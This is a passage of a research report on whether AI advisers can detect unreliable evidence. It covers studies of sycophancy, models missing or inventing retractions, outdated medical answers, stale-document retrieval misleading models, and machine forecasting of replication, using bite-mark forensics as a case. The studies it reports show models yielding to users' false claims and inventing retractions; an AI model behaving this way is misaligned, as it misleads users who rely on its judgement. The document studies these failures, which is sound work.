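Kumar and Chopra did not test whether their models could still benefit from correct notes after the removal. The closest evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues, who zeroed out 1,000 of the billions of weights in two open models, choosing weights that contributed to agreement with users' unsupported claims. Llama-3.1 then gave in to users 38 percent of the time, down from 57 percent, and its general abilities stayed largely intact.

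Llama-3.1 also became worse at accepting corrections. When a reliable source gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86 on average, compared with 6.14 before. A rise of 6.14 would take an answer's probability from 10 percent to 98 percent, while a rise of 2.86 would take it only to 66 percent. False claims from reliable sources lost less of their influence than true ones did in Llama-3.1, but more in the other model, Qwen2.5.

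Training models to resist pressure can also make them less likely to correct their mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained Llama-3.1 gave in to users 33 points less often. But when its first answer was wrong and it then saw a passage of real evidence, it corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of users' valid corrections.

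The trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting correction is probably not inevitable. Before any such training, Qwen3-8B gave in to unsupported pressure 17 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for Llama-3.1, yet it corrected itself from evidence almost as often (54 percent, compared with 61 percent for Llama-3.1). *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, but like separate tendencies when it does.

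Whether deference is worth its risks depends mostly on how often the source is right. The DeepSeek-R1 results allow a rough calculation. Its accuracy was 92.4 percent when the physician was right and 18.7 percent when the physician was wrong, so if physicians are right a fraction p of the time,

accuracy = 18.7 + 73.7p percent

The model scored 54.3 percent alone, so a physician's endorsement helps on average if physicians are right more than 48 percent of the time. With physicians who are right 90 percent of the time, accuracy would rise to 85 percent. With a profession that is right 30 percent of the time, it would fall to 41. (This assumes that the physicians' mistakes are unrelated to the questions the model finds hard.)

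### From trivia to forensic literature

Kumar and Chopra counted flips only on questions the models had already answered correctly, and the notes were deliberately false. The flip rate therefore measures how vulnerable a model is to a false note, but not how often its users would get a wrong answer.

The people who wrote bite mark textbooks, by contrast, mostly believed what they said. An adviser that has learned about a method only from its practitioners also has no independent answer to abandon. Its deference would be harder to detect, because its answer would not change, and would probably be stronger. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models were swayed more often when their original answer had been wrong, possibly because they were less sure of it.

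Forensic literature is also more persuasive than a one-line note because it gives reasons and many sources repeat the same claim. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), all five models deferred more to several agreeing authorities than to one. Deferring more to several authorities is sensible if they reached their views independently, but the courts and textbooks that endorsed bite-mark analysis had often relied on each other.

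When sources conflict, language models tend to favour institutions over individuals. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 11 of 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals. This preference would have favoured the certifying board over Ron Fearnhead, the lone dentist who reported a false match in 1960. Since 2009 it could also favour the critics, because the National Research Council and PCAST are institutions too.

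Models can respond sensibly to a source's track record when they are given it. Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and the models followed the source more often as the figure rose. Forensic textbooks either give no accuracy figure or give one that is far too high. Removing the authority direction would not supply an accurate figure, because the procedure does not account for how reliable a field is. It could reduce an adviser's reliance on a sound DNA match as much as its reliance on a bite mark.

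## Do language models notice retracted and outdated research?

Language models often fail to notice retracted and outdated research when they answer from memory. The literature contains warnings as well as endorsements, and a model that had absorbed the warnings would be somewhat less likely to trust unreliable work. But different problems take different skills to detect. An adviser can look up a retraction in a database and find a reversed conclusion by comparing older sources with newer ones, but it has to read critically to recognise a study that was always too weak to support its conclusion.

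### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on an article. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), the usual reasons are serious errors, fabricated data or misconduct.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them and corrected or flagged most of the rest. The researchers asked the model 30 times to rate the quality of each paper's research from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

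The prompt did not ask about retractions, so the model might have left out some that it could have identified. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three open models without web access whether each paper had been retracted. The models were DeepSeek R1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, from early 2025, and GPT-OSS 120B, from August 2025. He used 161 of the same papers, all retracted months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS identified 29 of them, Gemma 25 and DeepSeek 19, so the models missed 82 to 88 percent. Their responses often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title and abstract, as if the models had checked that text and not what they learned in training.

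All three models missed the same 125 papers, so asking a second model would have helped little. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only about 98 of the same papers.

False alarms were rare. On ordinary papers from eight journals, the models wrongly classified a paper as retracted 55 times and correctly classified one as not retracted 48,977 times. That is an error rate of 0.11 percent, though it excludes nearly half of the responses, which contained no usable answer. Across the three models, a retracted paper was about 135 times as likely as an intact one to be classified as retracted. But retractions are also rare. Figures that *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites imply that journals have retracted about 0.12 percent of all papers. At that rate, a model that classified an arbitrary paper as retracted would be right about one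 time in seven. An answer of "not retracted" would provide almost no information, because the models also give that answer for most retracted papers.

Chatbots wrongly described papers as retracted much more often when the author was notorious. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave the April 2025 versions of 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications: 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with more retractions than anyone else, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots caught fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5 percent of the other authors' papers.

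The chatbots had apparently relied on Boldt's reputation instead of the status of each paper. An adviser can reasonably trust his remaining papers less, but it should say so rather than invent a retraction. When the researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again in July, some replies called a paper "worth double-checking". Metze considers this useless in practice. That seems a little harsh, because a user can check a paper in a minute. Such a warning is useful if the chatbots give it more often for retracted papers than for intact ones.

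A retraction also doesn't show that a paper's claims are false. A paper can be correct even if it was retracted for plagiarism or because the researchers had not obtained consent. Thelwall and colleagues excluded papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, extracted 61 claims from the others, and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. It answered positively about two thirds of the time. That is not an error rate, because other research may support some of the claims. But at least one of the claims it endorsed had been shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

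### Tools that can look papers up

A model with web access can look up retractions instead of relying on memory. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on ten of the most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

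| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted paper in an overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity, July 2025 | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS, July 2025 | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus, July 2025 | 0 | 6 |

The last three are products made for researchers, and they did worst. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* suggests this may be because several such tools rely on their own databases and do not regularly update them from the services that record retractions. The scoring was strict, since a reply that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The test used only 15 papers, so the differences between the general chatbots mean little.

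A tool can also avoid using retracted papers by failing to find them. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked chatbots 93 questions, each drawn from a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o (2024) based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 (early 2025) based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect weaker search rather than better judgment.

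ChatGPT still recommended retracted papers as of October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked it for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper that a journal had retracted in 2017, without mentioning the retraction. When they asked about a protein that regulates the immune response, it offered a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data as the "one authoritative citation". They don't name the model version, and two examples are too few to show how often this happens. Human researchers make the same mistake, and had cited the second paper 60 times since its retraction.

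### What should change after a withdrawal

When an adviser finds that a piece of evidence has been withdrawn, it still has to work out whether its conclusion should change. If a journal retracts one of five trials of a drug, the other four may still support the same conclusion.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this with small puzzles. In one, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority. The model should still choose B if B also has the highest score, and otherwise it should change its answer.

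Ten open models released in 2024 and 2025 all solved the original puzzle. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should stay the same. They often abandoned a conclusion that still held because one reason for it had been withdrawn. Two sets of logic problems showed the same imbalance, while a set of problems about following events in a story showed a slight imbalance in the other direction.

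When the models wrote a brief explanation before answering, the 46.7 percent rose to 74.5 percent. Telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped by only about 3 percentage points on average across the four sets. An adviser with this fault might tell a defence lawyer that the case had collapsed because the bite mark comparison was discredited, even though DNA also linked the defendant to the crime.

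### Conclusions that later evidence reversed

Medicine is a good field for testing whether language models know about reversed findings, because medical organisations regularly replace their own conclusions. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a question, and updates many of them. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turned Cochrane reviews into questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them.

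Eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, answered these 512 questions from memory. Six of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest verdicts. The other two, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the latest verdicts better.

The preference for old answers was small, though. The models gave the outdated verdict for 32 to 41 percent of the questions, and random guessing among the three verdicts would have given it for 33 percent. Hedging could also produce this pattern, because "not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 questions but the latest verdict for only 160. A model that always gave this answer would have matched the outdated verdict more often than the latest one. The results are stronger evidence that the models had learned little about these questions than that they had learned outdated answers.

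Vladika and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. In OLMo's training text, which is public, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones, probably because other writers have had longer to mention them.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question names a guideline and its year, and the options include the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The team tested 14 models, from GPT-4o (2024) to the small medical model MedGemma 1.5 (2026). GPT-5, from August 2025, chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the superseded one 15 percent.

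The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the superseded recommendation the correct answer. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of its previous level, depending on the model.

These results mostly don't conflict, because the two tests measure different things. Vladika and colleagues asked what a model answers when nobody mentions a date, while Guan and colleagues asked whether it could report what a particular year's guideline had recommended. A model might sometimes give outdated advice unprompted and still be unable to describe the 2012 guideline on request. Both studies also found that models know recent material less well. In the guideline test, accuracy on current recommendations was steadily lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop where the training data ended.

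If models learn old conclusions better because more documents repeat them, they should have recalled the superseded recommendations better than they did. Naming a year in the question may have helped them find the current version, but users rarely do that. Guan and colleagues also changed only the year, so other details of a question, written with the current guideline in mind, could still have pointed to the current answer.

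A lawyer challenging a conviction like Charles McCrory's may still need to know the standards of 1985. GPT-5 would answer such questions unreliably. When Guan and colleagues asked it about old and new recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026, it switched from the old to the new at the right time for fewer than 4 percent of the guidelines. For 78 percent, its answers followed no consistent pattern.

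### Does web search correct outdated answers?

Language models usually notice retracted and outdated research, but not always. In July 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, gave ten models live web search. Every model improved, to between 84 and 95 percent accuracy. The developers had expected search to lower accuracy on questions where the easiest answer to find online was foreign or out of date, but it didn't.

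Retrieving an outdated document can also lead a model to give an outdated answer to a question it answers correctly without any document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports this effect from tests of 12 models on 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. The models include Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers wrote the outdated documents in the same format as the current ones, so a model could not tell them apart by style.

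Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two systems that search the medical literature. Its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7 to 85.3 percent with one system and fell to 76.6 percent with the other. In one failure they examined, the model had found the right guideline but also several documents that disagreed with it. This suggests that search helps when it finds the current source and the model recognizes that this source replaces the others. A multiple-choice test may understate the difficulty, because a free-text answer can mix old and new advice. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) counts such hybrid answers separately.

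### Studies that were weak from the start

A study can be weak even if it is never retracted or superseded. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) built a test called MedEvidence from 284 conclusions in 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave each model the studies that the reviewers had used and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. The model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. Because the evidence was in the prompt, the models had little need to rely on memory.

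The 24 models all date from May 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 62 percent of answers correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60 percent. Accuracy rose with the reviewers' confidence in the evidence. It was lowest when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, because models tended to give a definite answer. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. The pattern persisted when a more detailed prompt told the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence. Extra training on medical text did not help and usually made the models worse.

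The researchers also found that DeepSeek-V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41 percent when none did. This result is less convincing than it looks, because they had used DeepSeek-V3 itself to judge whether each study agreed. The questions with full agreement were therefore ones it had already answered correctly from every study separately.

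Asking models for more criticism doesn't solve the problem. Thelwall asked three open models whether ordinary published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97 to 100 percent of the papers, depending on the journal, GPT-OSS in 58 to 95 percent, and DeepSeek R1 in 58 to 86 percent. In a rough check of 30 papers, Thelwall found the alleged error plausible in only two.

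A model that criticises everything is as uninformative as one that accepts everything. Even if Gemma 3 flagged every flawed paper, it would be at most 1.03 times as likely to flag a flawed paper as an ordinary one. An adviser needs to criticise weak studies more than strong ones, and a sceptical prompt can make a model more critical without making it better at telling them apart.

Models may contain more of this information than appears in their answers. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could read the strength of the evidence for a claim from a model's internal activity, but not from the grade the model stated. If that holds up, part of the failure is that information inside the model doesn't reach its answer. This may also have happened when GPT-4o judged the firearms examiner.

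Even an AI adviser that judged every published paper correctly would miss results that were never published. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when repeated. For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares to be 92 and 36 percent, a gap of 56 points. The 36 percent is rough because it comes from one project that repeated 100 studies, and a failed repetition doesn't prove the original wrong. One example in the paper is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Many experiments supported it before a large study across several laboratories found little sign of it in 2016. An adviser that retrieved only the earlier papers would find them in agreement.

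### Why a discredited forensic method is harder

None of these studies tested a model on a discredited forensic method. Recognizing one is probably harder than any of their tasks, because an adviser would have few warning signs to look for.

Journals retract individual articles, mostly for misconduct. They issued first retraction notices for 13,210 papers in 2023, 6,782 of them for reasons connected with paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. Rawson's team measured real wax bites but wrongly multiplied probabilities as if they were independent. Journals seldom retract a paper for an assumption that its whole field shares. An adviser could check every bite mark paper against a retraction database, find almost no retractions, and mistakenly conclude that the research is reliable.

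Checking for a reversal works best when an organisation replaces its own document. A new Cochrane review addresses the same question as the old one, so an adviser can tell which is current. The main findings against bite mark comparison came from outside the profession, so they didn't replace any of its papers, and new endorsements continued to appear afterwards.

Careful reading of each study would help more, but it could still miss the main weakness of bite mark comparison, which was the lack of a black-box study. That gap is not an error in any individual paper. To find it, an adviser would have to ask what evidence the method needs and then notice that nobody had collected it.

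## Can an unreliable field be recognised before it is discredited?

An unreliable field can be recognised only partly before it is discredited. A careful reader in about 1990 could have worked out that nobody had shown bite mark comparison to be accurate, but would have had to conclude the same about fingerprint comparison, which did much better once researchers tested it. Readers can mostly tell from a literature only that a method is untested, and an untested method may still be accurate.

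### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

For an adviser, judging a whole field is a slightly different problem from choosing between its experts. In *People v. Milone*, the dentists for the two sides disagreed about one bite mark. A juror could have used Goldman's list to pick the better dentist while still assuming that bite-mark comparison worked.

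Applied to the field as it stood in about 1990, the agreement of other experts would probably have misled an adviser most. Suppose expert X accepts a claim H, and then expert Y accepts it too. Goldman shows that Y's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by

P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y always copies X, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X 80 percent of the time, whether H is true or false. If one expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3, ten fully independent experts, each with that ratio, have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. One expert with nine such followers still has a ratio of 3.

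Goldman thinks a layperson can often presume that scientists are partly independent of one another, because they criticise each other's work. That presumption would often have been wrong about the courts and textbooks that endorsed bite-mark evidence, and an adviser could have discovered this in 1990 by following the citations.

Credentials would have misled it for a similar reason. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because certifiers approve trainees who have learned the methods and accept the facts that the certifiers consider fundamental. A certificate from the dentists' board was therefore no more reliable than the method.

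Experts' interests would have given only a weak warning. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5 percent of those funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those funded by nonprofit organisations. Dentists who testified regularly had a stake in their method, but so did every fingerprint examiner and DNA analyst in theirs. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating how much its evidence proves. Outsiders find this hard to detect, because the other experts they might ask have the same bias.

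An AI adviser could have been misled or warned by experts' arguments, depending on how it assessed them. Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't follow the details might still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. He admits that polish is a poor guide, because a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. The adviser could instead check whether the premises support the conclusion. Goldman expects laypeople to find this difficult, but anyone could see without dental training that unique teeth are of little use for identifying a biter if skin distorts the marks they leave. A statistician could also have asked in 1984 why Raymond Rawson's team had treated the positions of neighbouring teeth as independent. An AI adviser is trained on statistics textbooks as well as dental ones, so it is less of a novice than Goldman's layperson.

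Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Most people cannot predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomers were right. After enough correct predictions, a layperson has good reason to trust astronomers without understanding their calculations.

The clearest warning available about bite mark comparison was that almost no matches had been independently checked. Convictions could look like successes, but juries had often convicted partly because of the dentist's testimony. Forensic dentists did have a real record of identifying human remains from dental records, but that is a different task. Counting either as evidence for bite mark comparison would have given an adviser false reassurance.

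### Would the same signs condemn a sound method?

This suggests five signs to look for in a literature. A useful sign should be present for unsound methods and absent for sound ones, so the table also includes two methods that PCAST later judged valid. The entries are rough judgments.

| Sign | Bite marks, about 1990 | Fingerprints, about 1990 | DNA from one person, mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large study with known right answers | Yes | Yes | No |
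| Validation only by practitioners | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Court rulings cited as proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside scientific evidence |
| Claims of zero or almost zero error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criticism only from outside the field | No | Little criticism from anyone | No |

Fingerprint comparison shows nearly as many warning signs as bite mark comparison. The FBI did not publish its black-box study of fingerprint examiners until 2011, after courts had accepted their testimony for about a century. It found the examiners fairly accurate, though much less so than the former head of the FBI's unit had claimed. An adviser in 1990 would have been right to say that nobody knew the error rate, but wrong to call fingerprint comparison worthless because of these signs.

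The other signs have more specific problems:

- **Validation only by practitioners** is normal where nobody else has the skill. It is more worrying if outsiders also have no way to check the results, as they can with an eclipse.
- **Court rulings** appear in the legal literature on every method, because courts follow precedent. They are a warning when the trail of citations ends at a ruling and never reaches any data.
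- **Claims of zero error** show that the people who make them are badly calibrated. They reveal little about the method, since many people called DNA analysis infallible too.

In this form, criticism from outside the field is the least useful sign. It would have missed bite-mark analysis, because Ron Fearnhead, who reported a false match in 1960, was a dentist. It would also wrongly flag evolutionary biology, whose best-known opponents are creationists.

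A better question is whether the field answered its critics with a test. Scientists did so with DNA, but the best-known bite mark studies of the 1980s examined how much people's teeth differ, not whether dentists could avoid a false match like Fearnhead's.

An adviser in 1990 would have needed to think about bite marks themselves to get from "untested" to "probably unreliable". One reason for doubt was that skin distorts a bite. Another was Fearnhead's false match in food, which holds its shape better than skin. Neither proves that the method fails, but both give more reason to doubt bite marks than fingerprints.

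### How well people forecast replication

Researchers have run much larger tests of a related skill, predicting whether a published result will hold up when someone repeats the study with new data. The largest effort is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme manager who conceived it wanted a kind of credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026).

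*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. Counting each paper equally, 49 percent replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

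The "about half" figure depends on how success is defined, because thirteen ways of judging it gave rates from 29 to 75 percent. A failed replication also doesn't show that the original claim was false. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that if a result in experimental economics only just reaches the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05), a replication of the same size would succeed about one time in four. But a failure would raise the probability that the true effect is close to zero only from 16 to 21 percent, since small studies often miss real effects.

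SCORE also asked people to forecast the results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasting methods across 3,000 papers. In one, participants traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, and the researchers treated the market price as the probability of replication. In the other, small groups discussed each paper and gave estimates, which the researchers combined.

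The team checked both approaches against 37 replications. The markets typically classified 73 percent of them correctly and the discussion groups 68 percent, depending somewhat on how the researchers combined the forecasts. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either approach would rank the right one higher about 76 percent of the time. (Press coverage often gives slightly higher accuracy figures, which match the best versions of each approach.)

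These forecasts are clearly informative, but 37 is a small sample, so a forecaster whose true accuracy was anywhere between about 57 and 85 percent could easily have scored 73 percent.

Vu and Faridani's simple formula forecasts whether a study will replicate using only the original p-value and an estimate of how large effects usually are in that literature. Across earlier replication projects, its average squared error was lower than that of prediction markets. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues found in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science* that a paper's wording also helps predict replication, even after they accounted for many features of the study and its authors. Both results suggest that an automated reader should be able to make useful forecasts.

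### Machines as forecasters

In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three systems for SCORE and found that none could separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The systems partly matched the spread of human experts' judgments, which they were designed to predict. A system that learns to imitate experts can at best be as accurate as they are, and these were less accurate.

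Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. They trained algorithmic traders on the outcomes of 402 replications and let them trade on 30 new ones. The traders' market predicted that all 30 studies would replicate, but only 17 did. Its accuracy was 57 percent, the same as an adviser would get by believing every paper.

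When human researchers joined the market, 16 of its 30 predictions were correct. Chakravorti and colleagues still conclude that mixed markets mostly match or beat machine-only ones, because the mixed markets' prices were closer to the outcomes in four of six disciplines. That is weak evidence, since each discipline had only five studies.

An earlier market of this type had seemed far more promising. Penn State reported about 90 percent accuracy, but the bots scored only about 68 of 192 papers. An adviser can reasonably decline to answer, though this makes its accuracy hard to compare with that of a system that has to judge every paper.

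The most recent large test is a public competition that the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit organisation that coordinated SCORE's replications, launched in 2025. Teams could use language models, agents or any other automated method. For each claim, they submitted a probability of replication, and the organisers calculated a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure

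Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. One who could sort claims into two groups, with replication rates of 70 and 30 percent, and gave those rates as forecasts would score 0.21. The Center for Open Science would consider models a workable way to evaluate research only if they consistently scored below 0.20.

| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
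|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points (78% and 33%) |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

Scores improved so much after the first round that it would now be wrong to say machines cannot forecast replication. But the scores come from each team's best set of predictions, so a team that submitted several sets had more chances to score well by luck. The published summaries also don't separate language models from other methods.

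The third round is the most relevant to an adviser. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and the teams could train on the first round's outcomes before the second. The third round used claims from a different project, about health behaviour, where 46 percent replicated, compared with 52 to 55 percent in the earlier rounds. The models still ranked the claims fairly well, but they were overconfident about the ones they rated highest. The Center for Open Science suspects that the teams had anchored on the earlier replication rate, though 41 claims are too few to be sure. If a modest change of subject hurts calibration, a change from social science to forensic dentistry could hurt it much more.

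### Language models as participants and as analysts

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology studies as if they were participants. They collected 1,000 responses for each experimental setup and checked whether the original effect appeared. Nine of the 14 effects had held up in earlier replications with people, and five had not.

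The headline result is an F1 score of 77 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that replicated with the share of actual successes that the model predicted. Mistral gave usable answers for 11 studies, seven of which had replicated. It correctly predicted five of those seven successes and wrongly predicted success for one of the four failures. Predicting success for all 11 studies would have given a slightly higher F1 score of 78 percent.

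Mistral got eight of the 11 studies right, one more than if it had predicted that every study would replicate. A difference of one study isn't evidence of skill, particularly as the researchers tried several settings for each model and this result was among the best. The replication results had also been public since 2018, so the models' training data may have included them.

A language model can also reanalyse a study's original data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data for 180 SCORE studies. In the 82 that allowed a comparison with human analysts, the model reached the original conclusion 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the analysts.

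Holtdirk and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model was more accurate, because it was following the paper, while the human analysts were free to choose other defensible methods. The model's estimates correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) but hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11). This could be a mild form of deference. Instructing the model to be sceptical made little difference to how often it recovered the published effect.

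### Why a shared premise is different

Even if these tools improve until they predict replication very well, they could still miss a field like bite mark comparison, because a replication normally keeps the original study's assumptions. If a team had repeated Rawson's study in 1990 with 400 new wax bites and the same multiplication, it would almost certainly have produced another number in the trillions, and the study would have replicated even though its conclusion was wrong. Mary Bush found the problem by using a different kind of check.

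Forecasters also learn mainly from differences between papers, such as sample size or p-value. A premise that every paper in a field accepts does not vary within that field, so a model can't learn its effect there. To learn which kinds of premise fail, it would need many examples of whole fields that succeeded or failed. The 402 replications that trained Chakravorti's traders came from ten disciplines, and 252 of them were in psychology. SCORE would not help much either, because its replication rates ranged from 43 to 63 percent across six disciplines, and Tyner and colleagues could not rule out that these differences were due to chance.

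Forecasts for single papers also don't show how likely it is that most of a field is wrong, because they don't show whether the papers' errors are independent. If 100 papers each have an 80 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, about 80 will be right, and there is practically no chance that most are wrong. But if all 100 depend on one premise that is 80 percent likely to be true, and are right whenever it is, there is a 20 percent chance that all are wrong. Over many such fields, a forecaster who gives each paper 80 percent is equally well calibrated in both situations.

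The useful cues may also be missing. SCORE selected quantitative papers that reported a statistical test, whereas much of the support for bite-mark analysis came from case reports, guidelines and court rulings. Vu and Faridani's formula doesn't work on a document without a p-value.

People who forecast replication might be able to use some of the same skill to judge a field's premises, since they probably already ask whether a claim is plausible at all. But no SCORE result shows that they can judge a premise their whole profession accepts. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE's different measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, and concludes that broadly applicable shortcuts are unlikely.

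### The hindcast

A more direct test would be a hindcast, a forecast about the past by someone who doesn't know how things turned out. Weather and climate researchers use the same idea to check their models against old records. For an AI adviser, it could work like this:

1. Train a model only on text written before a cutoff, such as the end of 1990.
2. Choose a set of methods that experts accepted at the time, including some that later failed and some that held up.
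3. Ask the same neutral question about each, for example how often examiners would wrongly match samples from different sources.
4. Compare the answers with the error rates that researchers measured later.

The sound methods are essential. Without them, a model that distrusted everything would get a perfect score.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on a discredited forensic method. None of the forecasting studies above did so. Saynova's models were trained on text written after the replications they were predicting, and SCORE concerned single claims.

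Asking a current model to answer as if it were 1990 would be much easier, but it isn't a substitute, because nobody can be sure that its answers are unaffected by later exonerations described in its training data. Models are also bad at placing knowledge in time, as Guan and colleagues found with medical guidelines.

Hindsight can affect even a model trained on old text. A scanned article from 1985 may carry an editor's note from 2010, and a database may list a reprint under the original date. The choice of documents can also introduce hindsight. Lawyers and historians have had reasons to find and digitise early criticism of bite marks, so a collection of old texts assembled today could contain more of Fearnhead's writing and less of his opponents' than a reader in 1990 would have found.

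The later training on ratings is another possible leak, because if the raters are present-day people or models, they can pass on present-day attitudes such as a general suspicion of forensic evidence. The question can also hint at the answer, since few people would ask a model whether bite mark comparison is valid unless they had doubts. This is another reason to ask about many methods in the same words.

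Researchers' own hindsight is the hardest kind to keep out of a test. The five warning signs above, for example, come from looking back at a field that everyone now knows failed, so it's no surprise that most of them fit bite marks. A fair test would choose the signs first and then apply them to fields that played no part in that choice.

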